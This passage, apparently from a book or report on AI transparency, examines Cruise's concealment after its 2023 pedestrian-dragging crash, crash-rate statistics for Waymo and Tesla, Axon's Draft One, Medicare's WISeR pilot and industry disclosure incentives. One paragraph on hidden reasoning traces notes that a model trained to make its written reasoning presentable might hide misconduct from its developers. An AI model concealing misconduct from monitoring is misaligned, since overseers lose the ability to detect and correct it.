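Here, s is the driver's steering command for one video frame, ŝ is the network's, and N is the number of frames. If the driver steered 5 degrees left and the network produced 3, that frame would add 2² = 4 to the sum. The formula has no term for a cyclist or a lane, so the network learns which features to detect, and nobody labels them. Tesla adopted an end-to-end design for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached most customers in 2024, and said the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The design is attractive because programmers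 can't write a rule for every situation on the road.

Crashes are harder to investigate when a car uses an end-to-end network, because the log shows what the cameras recorded and what the car did, with no labelled steps in between. Some developers train the whole system together but keep intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects. However, a cyclist's presence on that list doesn't prove that the steering depended on the cyclist, and neither does a heat map. A better method is to replay the recording with the cyclist edited out and see whether the steering changes. An outside investigator can do this only with the recording and the exact version of the software, both of which the company holds. End-to-end networks are also harder to repair, because engineers usually have to retrain them rather than correct a faulty rule in one module. Retraining may change how the car drives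 in other situations, so they need to test it again in full.

### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise was General Motors' (GM) robotaxi company. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger services. In August 2023 the CPUC (2023) announced that Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any time of day.

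On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, then fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

An engineering firm hired by Cruise traced the fault. The software had correctly identified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, but it misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the Cruise car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The software also failed to detect that the car was already in the outermost lane. Investigators could be this specific because the software recorded these outputs separately.

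By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise staff had planned to disclose the dragging to officials by playing a 45-second video, without describing it aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The DMV said in its order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. By the CPUC's count, Cruise went 15 days without giving it a full account.

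Cruise also had to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. It gave NHTSA the full video on 3 October but left the dragging out of its written report that day, although the form asked what happened after the crash. Cruise omitted it again from a second report eight days later. It first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

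The DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise halted operations nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, as Fortune (2024) reported. Cruise's chief executive and other senior staff left.

Cruise received three fines in 2024, totaling about $2.1 million. The CPUC imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million. Cruise then accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. SFist (2024) reported that Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million.

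In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business (GM, 2024). It had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*.

### The crash and the concealment

The DMV gave two grounds for the suspension. The first was that the cars were unsafe, because a car that drags someone may be unable to respond properly after hitting a pedestrian. This would have applied even if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first day. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which made it harder for the DMV to judge the cars. The DMV did not say in its order whether either ground alone would have been enough.

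All three fines were for incomplete or false reporting, and none was for the collision. The recall dealt with the software fault. Cruise's law firm attributed the suspension to a "self-inflicted wound", and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise had a software fix ready within about a month, so the suspension might well have been shorter if the company had been candid, but this is a guess.

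A severe crash can end a driverless programme even without a dispute about disclosure. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) list Cruise and Uber as companies whose programmes shut down after a single crash. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. They also mention a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone. Waymo has continued to operate since federal investigators opened an inquiry, but the child's injuries were minor.

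GM attributed its decision to the time and money it would need to expand the service and to growing competition. The suspension probably made both problems worse, since Waymo kept expanding while Cruise was off the road, but GM might have given up anyway.

None of the regulators asked Cruise for an interpretable network, and they had let its cars carry paying passengers without one. On 3 October, the DMV needed Cruise to state that the car had dragged a woman 20 feet, and Cruise did not.

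### The American reporting order

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA generally does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it investigates problems afterwards. The agency issued a Standing General Order in June 2021 to find these problems. The order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. It covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in which a person has to watch the road and stay ready to take over.

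At first, operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact, even when a car scraped its underside entering a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set a $1,000 property-damage threshold for minor crashes, close to what many states use for human drivers. It also gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer required reports of some driver-assistance crashes in which the only consequence was a tow. A fall in reports after that date could reflect the new rules instead of safer cars. The amended form left out the crash's zip code, which researchers use to compare similar streets, but NHTSA restored it that September.

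The order still has a large gap, because companies must report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can tell how often other companies' cars crash, because only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. NHTSA did require Cruise to report its miles by zip code as part of the 2024 settlement, but GM closed the service two and a half months later.

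### Why raw counts mislead

The IIHS study shows how much the missing mileage matters. Its researchers began with 1,692 reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, and cases where the automation was off or no real crash had occurred, which left 736. After reading each description, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 159 of these to the police, even counting the doubtful cases.

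Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, and 64 of these passed the test. The cars had driven about 50 million miles. Over the same period and in the same urban areas, people drove about 222 billion miles and were involved in 900,509 crashes that police recorded. Different ways of comparing these figures lead to opposite conclusions:

| Comparison | Waymo | Human drivers | Apparent result |
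| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of incidents | 372 | 900,509 | Waymo is thousands of times safer |
| All reported incidents per million miles | 372 ÷ 50 = 7.4 | 900,509 ÷ 222,000 = 4.06 | Waymo is nearly twice as bad |
| Crashes a person would report, per million miles | 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 | 4.06 | Waymo's rate is 68% lower |

The first comparison doesn't account for miles driven, and the second compares crashes as minor as a scraped bumper with crashes that someone thought serious enough to report to the police. Only the third is fair, and its result depends on the place. Human drivers had 4.63 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco, so a fleet with three would be better than the local drivers in Phoenix and worse than those in San Francisco. For the same reason, Teoh and colleagues left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet go.

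News stories often report only the number of crashes. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, also reports the rate, explaining that Waymo's crashes in the city tripled as the fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, gives a count for the first two months of Tesla's new robotaxi service that can't be interpreted without the mileage. Eight crashes would be a rate of 8 per million miles if the cars had driven 1 million miles, but 0.8 if they had driven 10 million. Readers would also need to know how many of the crashes were serious.

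### Waymo's published record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In California alone, they completed about 1.53 million driverless rides that September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

The company publishes its mileage, a list of its crashes and its calculations, so that others can repeat them. For each type of crash, it estimates how many there would have been if average local drivers had covered the same distance. For crashes in which anyone was hurt, the human rate is 3.77 per million miles and Waymo's is 0.67:

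Expected with human drivers: 3.77 × 271.3 = 1,023

Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 = 182

Difference: 1,023 − 182 = 841 fewer crashes, or 82%

Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently applying it to 56.7 million miles of driving.

The human crash rate is itself an estimate. Waymo raises it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since people crash more often on busy streets. These corrections are reasonable but have large effects. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human injury-crash rate of 6.71 per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 1.27, using police records from a wider urban area without the corrections. Their figure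 for Waymo was also lower, because they counted fewer minor injuries. Across all cities, they found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's result. The agreement is good evidence, though they also relied on Waymo's mileage data and its descriptions of the crashes.

The results vary by place and type of crash. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two Waymo crashes. Waymo's more recent data show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Its smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, where injuries were 48% less common. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was usually the one in front.

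Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that human drivers set too low a standard. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a self-driving car could beat it and still drive worse than an attentive person. Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than human drivers does not make a car "safe", but they regard the average as a fair measure of whether the cars improve on current driving.

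The injury figures also look better because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as crashes that cause injuries. Hubbard notes, however, that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If these trips add traffic, some of the safety benefit could disappear.

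Other harms don't count as crashes. thevergetoday's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in federal data, so a city would need to record them separately. Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm conclusion, since human drivers would have only about six in 271 million miles at the rate in the IIHS study. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for them.

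### Tesla's confidential reports

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car. By September 2026 it had expanded to Dallas, and that month it launched a service with the Cybercab, a car designed to drive without a human. Many more Teslas use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which customers operate themselves.

The federal form lets a company ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a crash report from the public, including the description of what happened. For years Tesla routinely did so. When the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the withheld details, Tesla told the court in 2025 that rivals could use them to judge how well each version of its software worked. A description of a crash seems much less useful to a rival than the software's design.

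*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and that Tesla redacted the reasons from the public crash reports. The file behind the system's approval in the Netherlands is also not public. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA about the Cybercab, but that the public version contained no information.

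NHTSA can normally read what a company asks it to withhold from the public. Cruise's offence was to keep facts from regulators, whereas Tesla's confidentiality requests mainly affect researchers, journalists and other road users. A regulator may therefore know enough to let the cars operate while outsiders cannot check its judgement. Tesla's Cybercab service was already running when the blank answers appeared, so public disclosure was not a condition of starting it.

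The contrast with Waymo is only partial. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the crash descriptions they read, and about two-thirds of those came from Waymo. Tesla has also become more open about some crashes. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable report from Dallas in September 2026, in which a robotaxi hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes another report that classifies a collision as involving a remote operator. This classification matters because a crash caused by a person steering from an office provides little evidence about the network.

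Tesla publishes safety reports on Full Self-Driving and has claimed that the system has far fewer major collisions than human drivers. These figures mostly describe a person and a computer driving together, so they can't show how the software would perform alone. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of the company, counts 414 airbag crashes away from highways in the first nine months of 2026, an increase of 186% in a year, and argues that crashes are growing faster than miles driven. The share of miles driven away from highways also rose, from 36% to 42%, and city driving is harder. To settle the argument, an independent researcher would need Tesla's mileage by place and road type, and crash descriptions complete enough to sort by severity.

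### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes duties to share information part of the permission itself. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself, and the government can require it to collect and share safety information. The company must name an individual who is responsible for the information it provides. Giving false safety information or withholding it can be a crime, with heavier sentences if it is linked to a death or serious injury. Under such a law, a company in Cruise's position could not safely rely on a video alone to disclose what happened.

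The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame, and requires the government to publish an annual report on how the cars perform. Officials could use these powers to demand the recordings and software needed to replay an end-to-end network's decisions. Most of this is untested because the timetable the government set in 2025 puts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

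The Act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, which partly answers Streetsblog USA's objection. Measuring whether cars meet it will be difficult, because police record crashes by all kinds of drivers and nobody records how many miles the careful ones drive. In tests, Waymo already compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but it says it lacks the mileage data to turn that model into a crash rate.

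## Why companies give transparency a low priority

In Britain, companies that run self-driving cars will have to share safety information. Most AI developers have no such duty and decide how much to publish. Waymo publishes its crash record, while Tesla has fought to keep details of its crashes private, and each choice suited the company's business. For most vendors, the drawbacks of openness are certain and come early, but it benefits them only if customers notice.

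### What openness costs

Good documentation takes skilled staff. For a network that reads chest X-rays, someone has to trace which hospitals supplied the images, find enough scans of children to test it on, and repeat the tests whenever engineers retrain it. If this costs $300,000 a year, a vendor with 500 customers needs $600 from each, but a start-up with ten needs $30,000 from each.

In January 2025, American regulators began requiring developers of certified medical-record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including who paid for it and how well it performed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the health department finalised a rule in October that ends this requirement on 28 December, partly because it judged that the burden discouraged investment. The department expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, but the rule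 also drops many unrelated requirements, so the figure doesn't show what documentation costs.

Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some kinds of information than others. A rival that obtained a network's weights could run the product without paying to train it, and a rival that learned which data went into it would know what to buy. An error rate gives a rival almost nothing to copy. A vendor may still want to withhold it to avoid losing sales to a rival with a better rate, but that is a separate motive from protecting a trade secret.

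Records can also create liability. Suppose a vendor's private tests show that its network misses pneumonia more often in children than in adults. If the vendor publishes the result, it can later cite the warning in its defense. If it keeps the result private, a misdiagnosed child's lawyer may obtain it and show that the vendor knew. A vendor that never ran the test has no such record, although a court might still decide that it should have tested. Cruise was punished for hiding what it knew, but only because regulators had required it to report crashes.

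Companies gain less from honest disclosure when buyers can't tell it from misleading disclosure. Epic's accuracy figures for its sepsis alert were true, but they relied on a definition of sepsis that made the product look better. A competitor that had tested its own product against a stricter definition and reported a lower figure would have looked worse to a hospital that compared only the two numbers. Developers don't always find out that users are confused. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) write that, according to people who build AI systems, professional users often don't admit when they don't understand an explanation.

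### When too few buyers check

An invented market shows how a vendor with a good product can lose money by being open. Two vendors sell software for reading X-rays to 100 hospitals at the same price, and each sale brings a profit of $20,000 a year. While both stay closed, each has 50 customers. One of them could document its product and publish good test results for $300,000 a year. Every hospital that checks such things would then choose the open vendor, and the others would go on splitting evenly. If n hospitals check, the open vendor gains half of them from its rival:

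change in yearly profit = (n ÷ 2) × $20,000 − $300,000

| Hospitals that check | Extra customers | Extra profit before costs | After paying for openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | $100,000 | −$200,000 |
| 30 | 15 | $300,000 | $0 |
| 60 | 30 | $600,000 | +$300,000 |

Publishing is profitable for a vendor only if more than 30 hospitals check. Above that number, a rival with equally good results has the same reason to publish. Once it does, the two vendors split the hospitals again, and each is $300,000 a year worse off than when neither published. The hospitals are better informed, but the vendors have little reason to encourage them to start checking.

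Hospitals have a similar problem among themselves, because one that studies the documentation pays for the work alone, while every other customer benefits if the vendor starts to publish. Most American hospitals with predictive models test them on their own data, which would be more than enough in the invented market. But tests that a hospital runs after signing the contract can't affect its choice of vendor.

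Economic theory gives one reason to expect more openness than this. Suppose three products find 95%, 90% and 80% of pneumonias, and buyers know these figures but not which vendor has which. The vendor with 95% publishes its result. Buyers then expect an average of 85% from the other two, so the vendor with 90% publishes too, and buyers can tell that the remaining vendor has the worst product. This argument assumes that publishing costs little and that buyers treat silence as bad news. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the second assumption with laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) and found that players were not suspicious enough of people who withheld information. If hospital buyers are similar, a vendor with mediocre results can do well by not publishing them.

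### Friction that users dislike

If an explanation takes 20 seconds to read and a radiologist looks at 60 scans a day, reading the explanations takes 20 minutes a day. The vendor may lose sales because of that extra time, even if the explanations prevent mistakes that would have cost the hospital more.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied whether friction can reduce overreliance on AI and how users feel about the friction. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with either an explanation or the AI's stated confidence. Others faced one of three kinds of friction. They had to ask for the suggestion, wait for it, or make their own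 choice before seeing it.

Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the added friction than with the ordinary explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average.

A company that chose between these designs by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to pick one that let more errors through. However, the participants had little to lose from a mistake about carbohydrates, and a hospital that bears the consequences of its errors might judge the designs differently. *Who Goes First?* (Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who used AI to read X-rays. Those who had to record their own findings first rated the AI's advice as less useful. This pattern is similar to that of the meal experiment, but the group was small and the study was not a replication.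 Those radiologists also agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so some of their dislike may have been reasonable.

Explanations and warnings take time, so a company that measures success by speed or daily use will find reasons to shorten them. A forced pause also takes time, but it isn't transparency because it gives users no information.

### What developers report and publish

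Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed 52 builders of AI systems and interviewed seven more. All of them worked on transparency, many for health care, government or finance. Their main motive was to debug their models and make them more accurate, and complying with laws or audits came last. One said that management put business first and would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Twenty-one of the 52 had only an advisory role in decisions about AI. Interviewees also said that young companies were more open to transparency because they had fewer old systems to adapt, which suggests that the burden is not always heaviest for start-ups.

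Some builders also doubted that the available tools were worth using. Of the 19 who answered a question about explanation methods, 12 distrusted them and seven were sceptical or unsure. A developer who believes that heat maps are misleading has a legitimate reason to leave them out, but that belief doesn't justify leaving out test results.

The study is small, and only 19 people finished the whole survey. It dates from March 2023, before the European Union adopted its AI Act. The researchers sought out people with experience of transparency work, so developers in general probably gave transparency even less attention.

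In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies that develop the largest models on 100 questions about what they disclose. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023.

The fall comes partly from changes to the measurement. The researchers made several questions harder and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Without those four, the average would have been about 49, still lower than in 2024, but the harder questions may explain some of the remaining difference.

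Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies all have an incentive to avoid a low score but little incentive to stand out. Although xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, shared nothing about their training data or the risks of their models, both have found plenty of customers.

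Developers have also withheld information that they could easily show. A reasoning model writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of this text and hid the original. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the text. In May 2025 Google replaced the raw text of its Gemini models with summaries, and Anthropic's new Claude 4 models also summarised long reasoning.

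Companies have a commercial motive to hide a model's written reasoning, because rivals can train their own models on it. There is a safety argument for hiding it too, since a company that showed the reasoning to customers would be tempted to train the model to make it presentable, and might then no longer spot the model's misconduct in it. In any case, the written reasoning isn't a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. But a doctor or teacher who sees only a summary can't check the original for factual mistakes, and has to trust another program to have summarised it properly.

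### Axon's disappearing drafts

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, also sells Draft One, a program that uses a version of ChatGPT to draft police reports from the audio recorded by an officer's camera. The draft has gaps in brackets for the officer to fill in. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, sign a statement that they have reviewed it, and copy the text into the police report. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

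In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that nobody could tell afterwards which sentences in a report the software had written. If a report says that a suspect "made a threatening gesture", the officer may have seen the gesture, or the software may have inferred it from the audio.

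Axon deliberately chose not to store the original draft. At a round-table discussion, the product manager responsible said the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Prosecutors may have to hand relevant records to the defence, and a stored draft would let a defence lawyer see what, if anything, an officer had changed.

Police forces could not easily find out how much they used Draft One. Axon's software kept logs for each report and each officer, but it could not list all the reports written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce such a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025, but only because it required each one to end with a line disclosing the use of AI, which let staff search for the words "draft one".

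When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-written reports, an Axon employee first told the police that they would have to go through each officer's log. Axon then wrote that it tracked the use of Draft One internally, and exported the data for them, so the work of producing a list can't have been the obstacle. An administrator in Frederick had a different worry about the request, and wrote to Axon: "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them."

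Axon argues that an officer who uses a word processor doesn't have to save every draft. EFF replies that a word processor records one person's work, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of an officer and a company's software. Axon has a point, because the officer signs the final version and is responsible for it, and a defence lawyer who obtains the camera recording can compare it with the report. But a police force would need the drafts as well as the recordings to measure how often officers accept the software's mistakes.

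More competition might not have solved this problem. Draft One's customers are police forces, which have their own reasons to prefer fewer records. Defendants would gain most from the drafts, but they don't buy the software. EFF also points out that companies increasingly sell such products in bundles, so a force that already uses Axon's cameras may adopt Axon's report-writing software without comparing it with others. California has since passed a law requiring police to keep the first draft.

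Some prosecutors have refused AI-assisted police reports. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept them for now because of concerns about the products on the market, but it did not rule out relying on them later.

Axon promotes Draft One, its AI report-writing software, mainly as a way to save time. Its chief executive has said that the software could free up 25% of an officer's day, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). In Heber City, Utah, an AI-written report claimed that an officer had turned into a frog after the software picked up a Disney film in the background. A sergeant there said that such tools saved him six to eight hours a week.

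The best study, *No Man's Hand* (2024), found that Draft One did not save officers a statistically significant amount of time. Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, comparing how long 85 officers took to write 755 reports with and without the program. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also tried it and decided against it because it didn't save enough time. Other forces report large time savings, but mostly without a comparison group.

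Lafayette's officers had similar complaints about another Axon product, Form One, which fills in names and addresses. One wrote that errors meant a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon answered that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product. Anchorage's decision suggests that a police force will reject an opaque tool if it doesn't deliver the promised benefit, and a force can measure whether a tool saves time without seeing inside the software.

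### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Secrecy protects the customer in Axon's case, while in a recent Medicare programme the vendors' pay gives them a reason to avoid scrutiny of their decisions. Medicare is the American government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its traditional form rarely makes doctors ask permission before a treatment, but since 1 January 2026 a pilot called WISeR has required this in six states for 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine. The government chose them because it considers them prone to waste or fraud. A private company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI.

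The companies receive up to 20% of the money that Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a treatment, according to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). At 20%, a company earns $1,000 for denying a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, built in two safeguards. A company gets nothing for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal, and its pay falls if it scores badly for accuracy and speed. But government records that EFF obtained through a lawsuit show that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, so even a company with the lowest scores would keep $900 of the $1,000.

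Figures from Texas, which the *Washington Post* reported in March, give some idea of the software's decisions. It approved 62% of requests at first, and this rose to 84% after review by a physician at Cohere Health, the company that runs the programme there, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Out of 1,000 requests, that means:

Approved at first: 620

Approved after human review: 840 − 620 = 220

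Still not approved: 1,000 − 840 = 160

Share of the held-back requests that reviewers approved: 220 ÷ 380 = 58%

Without documentation of what the software is supposed to do, it is unclear whether the 58% is an error rate. If the software recommended denying all 380 requests, the reviewers judged it wrong about most of them. But if its job was to approve the easy cases and pass the rest to a person, it may have worked as intended. The final approval rate of 84% is lower than the 92% or more in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, but a programme aimed at wasteful services should probably turn down more requests.

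CMS says that appropriately licensed clinicians decide every recommendation not to pay. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports this alongside EFF's concern that reviewers may lack the time or authority to overrule the software. In Texas, reviewers often overruled it, but the figures don't show whether they agreed with it too readily about the remaining 160.

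Most of what outsiders know about the companies comes from a lawsuit EFF filed in March. The first large set of records, released in September, showed that two companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, had denied more than it approved. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, although companies were supposed to respond within three days.

In October, EFF released more than 800 further pages, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026) introduce in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The pages include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies during the first three months. Hanson describes these letters for Newsweek in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had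 sent no decision letters. Virtix had sent blank or incomplete decision letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials. Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said the technical problems had not affected its clinical reviews. As Hanson notes, the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. But hospitals surveyed by Washington's hospital association reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that they used to complete in about two weeks.

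The payment system can't explain all of this. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was finished. A company that cared only about income from denials would hardly have offered to do that. The rushed start, six months after CMS announced the programme, probably explains many of the delays.

The incentive matters more for what the companies disclose. Patients and doctors can't switch to a more open reviewer, because CMS assigns one to each state. When Think Global Health contacted all six companies for *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, only Humata Health, in Oklahoma, answered in any depth, and Cohere referred questions to CMS. CMS collected data and demanded corrections, but it adopted the programme without giving patients enough information to judge the software, and outsiders learned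 about the problems only through a lawsuit.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Companies and governments also defend secrecy by arguing that openness would help people cheat. One builder in the Mozilla study, who worked on fraud detection, did not want to explain the system's decisions because the explanations would show fraudsters how to avoid it. Another warned that information about a security system could help people write malware that evades it. The Dutch government used the same argument to keep its SyRI model secret.

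Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that gaming is a problem only when people can easily change what the system measures without becoming more deserving. A borrower who pays every bill on time to raise a credit score hasn't cheated the lender, because they have become a safer borrower.

These conditions sometimes hold. If pupils learned that a marking program rewarded long essays and rare words, they could pad their work without writing any better. The case for keeping COMPAS secret is much weaker, since defendants can't change their age or past arrests. Even where publishing the formula would help people cheat, publishing the error rate usually wouldn't. Knowing that a program gives 8% of essays the wrong mark wouldn't help a pupil get a better one.

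Cofone argues that a company selling consumer products in a competitive market often has a legitimate trade secret to protect. The case for secrecy is weaker when software makes decisions about insurance, credit or public benefits, because the public needs to know that it is accurate. Companies can also limit who sees the sensitive parts. An auditor can examine the code under a confidentiality agreement, and the public can receive only the totals.

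The American insurer UnitedHealth gives Cofone an example. Its tool nH Predict estimated how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth called it a support tool, but an investigation by STAT found that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of its predictions. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against denials won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. If there were 100,000 denials, this would mean:

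Appeals: fewer than 100,000 ÷ 500 = 200

Denials reversed: about 0.9 × 200 = 180 at most

Denials left standing: at least 100,000 − 180 = 99,820

Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong may have been lower than nine-tenths. But a regulator who saw these two rates would have had good reason to investigate, and UnitedHealth could have disclosed both without revealing anything about the model. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to hand over policies, training materials and records of its internal AI review board, but did not order it to publish its source code.

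### Could compulsory explanations harm customers?

Behnam Mohammadi and three colleagues make a different case against forced openness, using a mathematical model of a market with two companies. Davis summarises it for Carnegie Mellon University in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*. The companies, such as two insurers that set prices with AI, choose how good their products are and how fully to explain their decisions. In some cases, customers are worse off when both companies explain everything, because the companies would offer better products if one or both explained less.

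Two companies that sell identical products usually have to compete on price, so each looks for a way to be different. If the law lets insurers choose how much to explain, one can attract customers who want detailed explanations while another offers less explanation at a lower price. If the law makes both explain everything, they lose this way to differ, and one might offer a cheaper and worse product instead. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend letting companies offer explanations as an option, at different levels.

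The result shows that compulsory explanations can harm customers, not that they usually do, and it depends on how the model represents customers' preferences. The model also assumes that people can choose between companies, but a defendant can't choose a court with a more open risk score, nor can a Medicare patient in Ohio choose the reviewer from Oklahoma. The model has little bearing on the disclosure of test results or crash records, because these help customers compare quality and a company that lowered its quality would have to disclose the drop.

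The recommendation to make explanations optional is more persuasive for shopping and ordinary insurance than for arrests or exam grades. Even for shopping and insurance, it assumes that customers can tell a good explanation from a bad one. If they can't, a company may do best by offering explanations that are pleasant to read but reveal little.

### Where openness sells

Some companies do find that openness helps them. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored highest in the 2025 transparency index, with 95, 72 and 66, while the other ten companies averaged about 30. All three sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that buys a model has lawyers and auditors who may ask where the training data came from, whereas most people who use a chatbot at home never will. With so few companies, this pattern is only suggestive. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports also scored considerably higher,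 so the ranking partly reflects effort.

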